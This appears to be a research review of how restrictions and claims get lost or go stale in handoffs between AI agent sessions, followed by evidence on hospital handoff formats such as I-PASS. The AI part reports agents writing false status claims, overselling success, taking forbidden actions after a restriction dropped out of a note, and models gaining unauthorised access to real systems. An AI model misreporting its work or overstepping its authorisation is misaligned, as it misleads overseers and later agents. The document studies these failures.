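They report several measures that are easy to confuse. "Preservation" means the note still makes the action conditional on resolving the problem. "Deactivation" means it no longer does, because the note dropped the restriction, postponed it or reduced it to a caveat. Two trials fitted neither definition. "Forbidden action" is the share of trials in which the executor chose something the original policy ruled out. "Completeness" records whether the note contains four facts: that the action is on hold, what has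 to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime.

The restriction got lost in five ways. The table gives the most damaging version of each.

| Rewording | What happened to the restriction in the note | Preservation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct state) | Passed on in full | 100% | 0% |
| Precedent substitution | A similar past case took the place of current approval | 61.7% | 24.2% |
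| Plan assimilation | It came after a plan, as a change to work already under way | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk surrounded it | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | The next agent was left to sort out the approval | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Compression | Several rounds of summarising shortened it | 2.8% | 31.9% |

Milder versions did less damage. Notes kept the restriction 65.8% of the time both when they put a deadline before it and in a condition called "ownership summary". Executors took a forbidden action in 28.3% and 30.8% of trials, respectively.

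Compression almost always destroyed the restriction, but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. Perhaps executors stay cautious when a note is vague, but not when it presents the decision as theirs. Counting only forbidden actions would miss most of the damaged notes. In a separate comparison, even light summarising deactivated the restriction in 25% of notes, but no executor took a forbidden action.

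When Sun and colleagues inserted all four facts into 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them damaged, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6% but left the notes unrepaired, so a later agent reading the same note without that instruction would be as prone to forbidden actions as the first agent had been.

The perfect score for direct state shows that executors obey a restriction they receive intact. The researchers supplied that restriction in full, so the score gives little evidence of whether an agent would write one down that well unprompted. Sun and colleagues also told the executors to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which must have raised the number of forbidden actions. A single model response simulated the "several rounds" of compression. The percentages therefore don't measure how often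 ordinary handoffs lose restrictions.

### Cases from real projects

In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a false claim straight into a status file, STATE.md. It had added four to-do items to an existing six but recorded the total as 14. When the user asked how six had become 14, the agent listed the folder, counted ten and corrected the file. The total was false when written, and without the user's question, the next session would have inherited it from a file meant to be trusted.

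In another session, an agent uploaded a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request, a batch of changes proposed for the main code. The pull request had been merged over an hour before the fix existed, so the main code did not have it. The claim was false when written, but it seems to have come from a stale belief that the pull request was still open.

A third agent uploaded a fix to a website's production system and then reported that the system was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version because the new one had not started yet. This claim, too, was false when written, and including the version number would have exposed the error.

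Once a user objected to a mistake of this kind, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user messages and a median of about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

In the most serious documented case, the false claim came from people rather than an earlier agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The description was already false when the models received it, but a model given a false description of its surroundings is in the same position whether a person or an earlier agent wrote it.

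### How common is this in deployed systems?

Nobody knows how often agents make false claims, and the published rates differ widely. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Zhang examined the same collection and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, which excludes errors like a wrong count of to-do items. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone worried about misconduct, but the higher one matters more to a successor building on the notes, since a small false claim can still send it in the wrong direction.

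The rate also depends on whose sessions are counted. Severe overselling appeared in only 0.1% of about 3,600 coding sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. SWE-chat contains only public projects whose developers agreed to publish their logs, so it may not resemble private company work.

The largest study of real use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), collected 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 sessions, in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Earlier classifications of agent failures, such as the MAST taxonomy for multi-agent systems, had used benchmark runs with no developer involved. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.6% of the episodes. Its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily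 become more frequent. These figures exclude false claims that no developer noticed, which are the most likely to survive into the next session.

Tang and colleagues also found that these episodes cluster. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Inherited false claims would produce this pattern, but so would difficult projects or developers who complain more. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking individual claims from one session's report into the next session's work, which Yang and colleagues list as a study still to be done.

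## Do agents check inherited claims before acting on them?

A wrong note does no harm until another session relies on it, and that session can often find the error by opening the source or running a command. Nakayashiki's experiments measure most directly whether agents do this, using the withdrawn discount ban described earlier as an example of a stale memory. The agents could check only two of their memories, and they usually chose the wrong two.

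### Six memories and two checks

In the main experiment a language model plays the growth manager of a software company. Each run has four steps.

1. On day 76, the agent inherits six one-line memories, each with a date and an archived source record. One of them reports that a discount brought in new customers but hurt renewals, and warns against using it again. The instructions describe the memories as generally reliable.
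2. The agent reads that a competitor has launched low prices and that fewer new users are completing the set-up. It has five options and can try one. Before committing, it may look up the source records of at most two memories, and it names those two along with the option it currently favours.
3. The archive returns the records. If a newer record has replaced one of them, the archive returns that too, so one check is enough to discover that a ban no longer holds.
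4. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting. The agent has no checks left and has to decide.

In half of the runs the discount memory included the bad result and the ban, and in the other half Nakayashiki replaced both with neutral text. The ban was also still in force in half of the runs. In the rest, a record from day 68 had withdrawn it, but the agent could not know this when choosing what to check. Finally, the archive either returned the two records the agent had asked for or used one of the two slots for a record the experimenter had picked. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI did 25 runs of each combination, 1,800 in all. A program scored each decision against the current record, so where the ban had been withdrawn, only choosing the discount counted as correct.

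Agents looked up the source of the ban in 20.1% of runs when the memory included the ban, and in 66.9% when it didn't. Picking two memories at random would have reached the source 33% of the time.

Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know why, but a published transcript suggests that once a ban has led an agent to drop an option, the agent has little reason to research that option. In the transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 ruled out the discount because the memory showed it damaging renewals, then spent both checks on memories that supported the options it preferred.

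After the withdrawal, agents choosing their own checks followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the discount record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Agents almost always acted on the newer record once they saw it. They decided correctly in all 32 runs where they had looked it up unprompted, but in only 2 of the other 118.

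The result held up in several repetitions.

| Test, with the ban withdrawn | Correct when the agent chose both checks | Correct with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording of the memories | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Main experiment rerun in random order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

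The supplier scenario includes a warning about a cheap vendor's late deliveries. The warning is out of date because the vendor then delivered well for two quarters. The table shows the second version of this scenario. In the first version, the contract ran out in three days but switching vendors took six weeks, so some agents sensibly refused to switch even after reading the newer record.

Models differed widely in how often they checked, and the same model could behave differently between experiments. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 never looked up the discount ban, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to do so in only 24% of runs. But Sonnet's failure rate was 64% in the rerun, which Nakayashiki could not explain, and Haiku looked up the vendor warning in every run of the corrected supplier scenario. A developer who has seen a model check its notes on one task shouldn't assume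 that it will do so on the next.

### Is skipping the check a mistake?

Nakayashiki made up both companies, their six memories and the records that overturned them, and gives no estimate of how often real prohibitions go stale, so we can't say how much harm the agents' habit does. When the ban still held, agents that chose their own checks made the right decision in 149 of 150 runs, usually without looking up the ban. If real bans are rarely withdrawn, an agent with only two checks may well do more good by using them on other claims.

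Whether an agent should check a claim also depends on how much harm an error would do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a sixty-day-old shipping address. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it from the memory alone.

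Nakayashiki's agents also had fewer checks available than many real agents have. A coding agent can usually rerun a test suite at any point. If it doesn't, the reason is either the time and money required or a failure to consider checking.

### What got agents to check the right memory

Redirecting a check by hand requires knowing which memory is stale, so it is no use as a remedy. Nakayashiki tested three measures that a developer could take.

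One was to allow more checks.

| Checks allowed | Agents that looked up the ban | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

When agents had four checks, they looked up the ban more often than chance, so they seem to have treated it as a low priority and checked it once they had covered the rest. Redirecting a check in this condition raised correct decisions by only 10.7 percentage points. But four checks for six memories is generous, and an agent with several hundred memories is more likely to face the conditions in the first two rows.

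Another was a freshness label, which gave the date of the latest source record next to each memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record, but only the newer discount record overturned what the memory said. The label did not materially redirect checking. Lookups of the discount record fell from 19.3% to 15.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while lookups of a memory about simpler sign-up forms, which also had a newer record, rose from 61% to 77%. A date can show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Nakayashiki calls the result inconclusive. The instructions may also have weakened the label's effect, because they told agents that the archive would return the original record, which gave them less reason to look for a new one.

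The third was a sentence telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of their options. Nakayashiki tested it with six memories, including three warnings, one of them stale. With two checks, lookups of the stale warning rose from 10% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing.

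This is an impressive result for a one-sentence rule, but the scenario made the task easier. The rule doesn't indicate which warning is stale, but agents with two checks could check two of the three warnings. With only one check, they found the stale warning 43.7% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick, and individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. The stale warning also happened to concern the option that had become tempting. The rule wouldn't apply to a claim like "payment tests pass", which isn't a prohibition.

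### Newer models and the wording of the instruction

A predecessor could leave a line in its notes about what to check first, instead of a general rule. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, tested such lines on a wider range of models. The agent could make only one check, and the discount memory no longer included the warning from its source, which can happen when an agent condenses a record. The line gave the memory's ID, a reason to check it (that it could overturn an option the agent wasn't planning to take), or both, with the reason first.

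| Model | No line | ID only | Reason only | Reason and ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 0 |

Each number is how many of 40 runs had the agent check the intended memory, and the numbers come from several rounds of the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol followed every version of the line. The three Claude models mostly ignored a line containing the ID, even when it also gave the reason. Opus 5 and Fable 5 had followed that reason every time it appeared on its own.

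Adding that the operator had set the instruction brought compliance back to at least 22 of 25 runs on all three. These models may treat an unexplained pointer in inherited text as a possible manipulation attempt, which would be a sensible precaution elsewhere. Nakayashiki tried to test this on open Llama models, using an add-on trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, and got mixed results.

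The pattern also appeared beyond the discount story, in 72 scenarios that other models had written. Fable 5.1 checked the intended memory in 285 of 288 runs when the line gave only the reason, and in 48 when it also gave the ID. Adding the ID made no difference for GPT-6 Astra. Without the line, 88.5% of Opus 5's checks were on the memory behind its current plan, which fits the explanation that agents research what they already intend to do.

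Checking correctly did not always lead to a better decision. In runs where the source's warning had been withdrawn, adding the reason raised Opus 5's correct decisions from 0 to 25 out of 25, but lowered Fable 5.1's rate of correct decisions by 32 percentage points. An instruction about checking therefore needs to be tested on the model that will receive it.

### Having the update and not using it

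Nakayashiki's agents nearly always acted on the newer record once they had it, but the archive labelled the old record as superseded and printed the new one underneath. Agents do much worse when they have to work out that one piece of information cancels another.

*STALE* tests this with long chat histories. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. Each scenario has three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request that assumes the old state still holds, such as one for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, and the model has to take the injury into account unprompted.

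The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for conflicts about a single fact, such as two different home cities, and the second is for conflicts where a change in one thing undermines another, as the broken leg does to the cycling.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old state | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
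| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The middle test most closely resembles inheriting a note. When a session is told to build refunds on top of the working payment code, the stale claim that the code works is part of its task. Gemini accepted such premises at least 70% of the time, even though it could usually identify the outdated fact when asked. The payment example is also one of the harder, indirect cases.

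Retrieving the update didn't help much. LightMem, a memory system that *STALE* tested with GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of the cases where the question assumed the old state, but still answered wrongly in 99% of those. Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new information. The outdated memory was among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store.

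CUPMEM, the prototype in the last row, makes that decision when new information arrives. A model compares the new information with older memories, including ones on related subjects, and marks each as current, stale, replaced or unknown. Only current memories can then support an answer. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on direct questions and on questions that assume the old state. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini without any such system. The choice of model for updating memories may also matter a lot. In a *StaleBench* (2026) test of another memory system, the memories given to the agent contradicted each other 65% of the time when a smaller model updated them and 3% of the time when a larger one did.

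Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, and newer models may well score higher, but Wang and colleagues were still citing 55.2% as the best model's result in October. The highest later score on *STALE* comes from *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), which reports that a method for repairing draft answers raised accuracy from 68.6% to 73.6%. The gap between noticing and acting also appeared on a different test. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models were better at recognising conflicting memories than at lowering their confidence or asking the user about them.

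### When the agent has to act

*STALE* scores answers to questions, while *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) scores what agents do with their tools. In a typical case, a customer agrees to a refund amount in one session and revises it in another, and the agent has to pay the refund in a later session. That last session doesn't mention the amount, so the agent can only get it from memory.

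When GPT-4.1-mini used a memory that searches for relevant passages, the search returned the latest value in 55 such sessions. The agent used that value in 30 of them and ignored it in 25 (45%). The old and new values often appeared side by side without dates, and the agent picked the old one, averaged the two or asked. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the scoring program missed some values that the agent had reformatted.

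Mishra and Mishra also planted stale records in the memories of customer-service agents. When they did so at the higher of two rates, success fell by 25 percentage points for agents whose memory combined search with a list of facts. It fell less for agents with other kinds of memory, and none of those smaller drops was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. It paid the right refund 75% of the time with a search-based memory and every time with memories that overwrite the old value.

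Given full transcripts of the earlier sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of cases, because it sometimes quoted the right amount and then declined to pay. It wrote that the trail "traces back only to my own confirmation messages" and asked for a supervisor to confirm. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a successor that reads an unsupported claim in its predecessor's notes would be right to ask for confirmation.

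Agents may also know that they should check and still not do it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested models on cases such as a note that a restaurant is open tonight, which someone wants to rely on next month. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name the right response, it chose "verify" in 89% of the cases that called for it. When it had to pick a tool, it picked the lookup tool in 56% of them. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the figures were 67% and 6%. Only 18 cases called for verifying, and the two sets of instructions differed in other ways, so the need to act may not be what caused the drop.

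### How long a claim can go unchecked

Suppose each session checks a particular claim with probability 0.2, about the rate for the discount ban, independently of the other sessions. The probability that the claim is still unchecked after $n$ sessions is $0.8^n$. After five sessions, about a third of such claims would still be unchecked ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

Sessions of the same project probably don't skip checks independently of each other. They often run on the same model, with the same notes and much the same plan, so whatever led one session to skip checking a claim is likely to lead the next one to skip it too. In Nakayashiki's main experiment, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 failed to look up the ban in 100% of runs, the three GPT-5.6 models in 92%, 88% and 68%, and Sonnet 5 in 24%. The average is 79%, close to the 80% assumed above. To see how much this dependence could matter, suppose that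 one of these six models, picked at random, runs every session of a project and skips the check at its own rate each time.

| Sessions | Still unchecked, independent sessions | Still unchecked, same model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% |

The two columns are almost equal at first and then diverge, because in a third of the projects the model never checks inherited claims. The interns who kept the medication lists were also rereading their own text, and most errors were still there on a later day.

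Both columns could be too pessimistic for a claim like "payment tests pass". That claim supports the plan of a session building refunds, and agents looked up the discount memory in 67% of runs when it contained no ban. If each session checked independently at that rate, fewer than one claim in 200 would go unchecked through five sessions. But Nakayashiki's agents were explicitly invited to check something, and a coding agent reading its notes may not be.

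A check also covers only the changes made before it. If session 2 reruns the payment tests and session 4 upgrades the library, the claim is stale again despite the recent check, and the count of unchecked sessions starts over.

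## Do structured handoffs reduce errors in hospitals?

In sign-outs recorded in 2006, most incoming doctors asked no questions and almost none repeated anything back. Hospitals have since tried to fix this by giving handoffs a standard format and requiring the receiver to respond. I-PASS, the most studied format, reliably makes handoffs more complete. It is less clear whether it protects patients, because the largest benefits come from studies by its developers, and the two randomised trials found no significant change in clinical outcomes.

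### The five parts of I-PASS

The name stands for the five parts listed in AHRQ's outline for hospitals. Here they are for an invented patient, a 71-year-old man whose day doctor is going home at 7 pm.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, "watcher" or unstable | Watcher |
| Patient summary | Why he is in hospital, what has happened since, the treatment | Came in yesterday with pneumonia. Antibiotics by drip, 2 litres of oxygen a minute. Kidneys slightly worse this morning. |
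| Action list | Tasks, each with a time and an owner | Night doctor checks the potassium result at 10 pm |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If he needs more than 4 litres of oxygen, examine him, order a chest X-ray and call intensive care |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor sums up, asks questions and restates the tasks | "Pneumonia, a watcher. Potassium at ten, intensive care if he goes above 4 litres. Would he want a ventilator?" |

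A watcher is a patient who is stable for now but worries the doctor, so the label depends on judgement. When orthopaedic teams in Boston adopted I-PASS, they called only 1.6% of their patients watchers. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) thought this was probably too low and pointed out that nobody has formally defined the three categories.

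Ordinary handoffs often include the first three parts in some order, so a structured handoff mainly adds the contingency plan and the synthesis. Without the plan, a night doctor who finds this man on 5 litres at 3 am has to work out alone whether the day team expected it.

### What read-back can catch

The synthesis builds on read-back, which pilots and nuclear plant operators use for critical messages. If the night doctor wrongly repeats back "intensive care if he goes above 14 litres", the day doctor hears the mistake and corrects it. Read-back also shows when the receiver has missed a task.

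Suppose a nurse turned the oxygen up to 4 litres at 6:30 pm, after the day doctor last looked. The day doctor says 2 litres, the night doctor repeats it, and the day doctor confirms it. The night doctor has heard correctly, but the patient is already at the 4-litre limit. Read-back would also miss the error if the day doctor had misread the chart. It can't catch omissions either. If the day doctor doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the night doctor has nothing to repeat.

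Under I-PASS, the receiver asks questions as well as repeating the information, and a good question can expose errors that repetition can't. "When did you last see him?" would reveal that the oxygen figure was an hour or two old. The question about the ventilator might reveal a do-not-resuscitate order that the day doctor forgot to mention. But the receiver has to think of the question, which is hard for someone who has never met the patient.

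The synthesis, in which the receiver sums up the handoff, is also easy to drop. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* describes an audit at Dongola Specialized Hospital in Sudan. After workshops and a new checklist, the share of handoffs with a summary statement rose from 11% to 93%, while the share in which the receiver summed up fell from 38% (14 of 37) to 3% (2 of 74). By a third round of checks, nearly every item had reached a high level. Doctors seem to have learned to fill in the form before they learned to sum up what they had been told.

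### The programme around the form

The hospitals in the main studies each combined a mnemonic with training and a campaign to change the hospital's culture, according to AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review published in 2025. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop, partly on general teamwork, and an hour of role-play and simulation. They could also work through a computer module alone. Senior doctors learned to watch real handoffs and give feedback, using a standard observation form. In a later version for hospitals in Argentina, the campaign included posters and stickers with the I-PASS logo.

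A hospital that adds the five headings to its record software has therefore adopted one item from a long list.

### Fewer errors after the programme

The first test, published in 2013, covered 1,255 admissions to two children's wards at one teaching hospital. The researchers used an earlier mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, moved handoffs to a quiet room, and merged the doctors' separate handoffs into one for the whole team. They then revised the mnemonic into I-PASS, added the observation by senior doctors and the campaign, and tried the new programme at nine children's hospitals. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the results from 10,740 admissions.

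Both studies counted medical errors (failures in care, harmful or not) and preventable adverse events (errors that caused harm). The table gives all rates per 100 admissions.

| What the researchers counted | Before | After | Difference | Admissions for each one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wards: medical errors | 33.8 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 6 |
| Two wards: preventable adverse events | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 56 |
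| Nine hospitals: medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Nine hospitals: preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Nine hospitals: non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 (could be chance) | – |

Preventable adverse events fell by 30% at the nine hospitals, or one fewer for every 71 patients admitted. Over the 5,224 admissions after the programme began, that is about 73 fewer harmful errors than the old rate would have produced. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, so if the programme caused the whole improvement, it did so while adding almost no time to handoffs once the doctors had done the training.

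The figure for harm on the two wards is much shakier. It rests on about 20 events before the change and 9 after it.

Neither study had a control group. The researchers compared each hospital before and after the handoff programme started, so the effects of any other improvements in the meantime would be credited to the programme. Staff also knew when it had started, and people who know that researchers are counting their errors may take more care.

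Non-preventable events barely changed. These are harms that good care would not have avoided, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug. They should have become rarer too if the later patients had been healthier or the nurses collecting the data less thorough. But other safety projects at the same hospitals could still explain the drop in preventable harm, since those projects would also have left non-preventable events unchanged.

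Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but rose at one of the other three after the programme. AHRQ reports no change in falls, hospital infections, errors during procedures or medication errors. Better handoffs might not prevent falls, but the medication result is more surprising, given how many drugs were missing from the interns' sign-outs described earlier.

### Thirty-two hospitals and a survey

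The nine hospitals were all children's hospitals with research staff on site. To test whether ordinary hospitals could get the same benefit, Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the programme at 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017 (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Most of the units were general wards for adults or children. Each hospital had outside coaches, who held monthly calls, visited for a day and reviewed the hospital's figures with local staff.

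Observers recorded all five parts in 20% of spoken handoffs before the programme and 66% at the end. For written handoffs, the share rose from 10% to 74%. Receivers gave a very good or excellent synthesis in 31% of observations at first and 83% later. With enough coaching, then, receivers can routinely do the part that failed in Dongola.

The main result is a 47% fall in harm from handoffs. Major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 for each year a resident worked, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3. The researchers got these numbers by asking residents each month how many of their recent patients had been harmed by a problematic handoff, not by reviewing patients' records.

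This is a much weaker measure than the one at the nine hospitals. The residents had been trained on how I-PASS prevents harm, and then reported whether harm had gone down. About 59% of them answered. Residents can report only harm that they noticed and traced to the handoff, and doctors often don't find out what the previous shift left out. Only 245 of the 1,942 reports came from before the programme, and each covered two to four weeks of work, so the starting rate for major harm is based on somewhere between 16 and 32 events.

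Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that the reporting was unblinded, but find it reassuring that the harm reports and the observers' ratings improved together. However, the people reporting harms and the observers both knew the programme was running, so the same bias could have affected both measures. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, but they designed the study before the company existed, and separate statisticians analysed the data.

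The 47% reduction is also hard to reconcile with the earlier 30%. The 30% applies to all preventable harm, while the 47% covers only harm that residents blamed on a handoff. If the programme had the same effect in both studies, handoffs would have to contribute to about 64% of all preventable harm (0.30 ÷ 0.47). That seems high, even if the training also improved how doctors talk to each other outside handoffs, so at least one of the two figures is probably too large.

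### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials deal better with other changes over time. Both randomised trials of I-PASS used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts with its usual handoffs and the units switch to the new programme one after another, in random order. In any given month, the researchers can compare units that have switched with units that haven't.

The first trial, published in 2018, took place in eight adult intensive care units at two American teaching hospitals. Clinicians said a poor handoff had left them unprepared after 35 of 343 handoffs (10.2%) under the old system and 53 of 740 (7.2%) under I-PASS. After statistical adjustment, the odds of being unprepared were 0.19 times as high with I-PASS, with a wide confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.74. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.68, so most of the apparent effect comes from the adjustment. Patients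 stayed in intensive care as long as before, spent as long on ventilators and needed a breathing tube put back in as often.

The second trial ran in six children's intensive care units in Argentina from July 2018 to May 2019. The hospitals used a Spanish version of nearly the whole programme, including the workshop, role-play, observation, feedback and posters. Trained reviewers then checked 1,465 patient records for 37 signs of possible harm.

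Doctors followed the format much more closely after the switch. Most items had appeared in fewer than half of handoffs before it, and some later appeared in more than 90%. The rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital (ratio between periods 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34). The doctors also didn't feel that communication had improved.

### Were the outcomes too insensitive?

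In response to these trials, AHRQ argues that handoffs have too little effect on outcomes such as length of stay and death for those measures to show a benefit that a count of medical errors would detect.

This argument is strong for length of stay, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose I-PASS prevents 1.4 harmful errors per 100 admissions, and each would have added three days to the patient's stay. The average stay then falls by $0.014 \times 3 = 0.042$ days, or about an hour. A trial with a few thousand patients could not detect that. The American trial wasn't mainly designed to, either. The aim in its registry entry, ISRCTN's *'UW-IPASS' curriculum to decrease errors in health-care provider communication*, was to reduce communication errors among staff.

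The reply is weaker for the Argentine trial, where the main outcome was preventable adverse events, the same outcome that fell by 30% in the nine-hospital study. A 30% fall would be a ratio of 0.70, just outside the trial's confidence interval. The Argentine hospitals also included the teamwork training, one of the parts of the programme that AHRQ suggests some later studies left out.

Other explanations are possible. The Argentine reviewers worked mostly from the records, so they would have missed unrecorded harm. In the nine-hospital study, nurses searched for errors every day and residents also reported them. Some Argentine units used the programme for only four months, and two had poor attendance at the role-play. Better handoffs may also have less to improve in intensive care. Even before I-PASS, the Argentine doctors spent six minutes on each patient, compared with 2.4 minutes in the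 nine-hospital study. A patient with a nurse close by all night also depends less on what one doctor tells another.

Defenders of I-PASS also argue that handoff training is now so well known that the control units in a modern trial already use some of what it teaches. This may be true in American hospitals, but in Argentina few of the staff interviewed had heard of I-PASS, and the control handoffs were poor.

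Leadership, history and local detail all affect the results of hospital studies, and a more general defence is that this makes randomised trials a bad way to study social change there. But these factors affect a before-and-after study at least as much, and it has no comparison group to reveal their effect. The Argentine result is good evidence that the programme doesn't automatically produce a 30% reduction. It comes from one trial in an unusual kind of ward, so it doesn't show that the original nine hospitals gained nothing.

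### How much harm is there to prevent?

Better handoffs can prevent only the harm that handoffs cause, and observational studies can easily overestimate that harm. Anaesthesia provides the clearest example because anaesthetists sometimes hand over to a colleague mid-operation.

In a 2018 study of more than 300,000 operations in Ontario, 44% of patients died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days if their anaesthetist had handed over completely to another, compared with 29% of other patients. Most of this gap arises because long and complicated operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, and the patients who need them do worse anyway. Adjusting for the recorded differences between patients cut the gap from 15 percentage points to about 7, which still looks alarming.

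In a trial published in 2022, researchers at 12 German hospitals randomly assigned about 1,800 patients having long operations either to a handover between anaesthetists or to one anaesthetist throughout. A similar set of bad outcomes followed 30% of the operations with a handover and 33% of those without. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support an increase of 7 points. The rest of the gap in Ontario was probably also due to differences between the patients that the hospital data didn't capture.

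The Quebec study of emergency departments described earlier, *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, may show a trace of the same problem. When the researchers counted actual handoffs, the risk of death was 1.11 times as high with a handoff (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). When they used shift-change times instead, it was 1.05 times as high. Doctors can't choose when a shift ends, so the second method should be less affected by differences between patients, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

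The German result doesn't carry over directly to a ward at night. An anaesthetist takes over a single patient, who is lying next to a monitor showing blood pressure and oxygen. If the outgoing colleague gets one of those numbers wrong, the anaesthetist can see the correct one within seconds. A night doctor may take over 20 patients in an office, from a sheet of paper.

### SBAR and the verdicts of the reviews

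SBAR is shorter than I-PASS, and nurses use it a lot, often when phoning a doctor. For the man with pneumonia, the nurse would give the situation (he now needs 5 litres of oxygen), the background (pneumonia, on 2 litres this afternoon), an assessment (he is getting worse) and a recommendation (come and see him now). SBAR suits a single urgent message. Its four standard parts include no contingency plan and no response from the receiver, though some versions add a read-back.

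AHRQ relies mainly on two earlier reviews of SBAR. The first, from 2018, found significantly better patient outcomes in five studies and no benefit in about a third of its studies, and rated the evidence as low in quality. The second, from 2021, examined whether staff use SBAR as intended. It found large improvements only in classrooms, and small to moderate ones on wards.

In a German trial, intensive care doctors used a longer version of SBAR as a handover checklist on a tablet. Unusually, they also used the tablet during the control periods, with a different checklist covering topics such as vaccination and insurance, so that the novelty of the tablet and the feeling of taking part in a study were the same throughout. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly, but patients had better organ-function scores in the first 24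 hours with the handover checklist.

Overall, AHRQ concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS probably improves patient outcomes, and with low certainty that SBAR may improve them. It found too few studies to judge any other handoff format.

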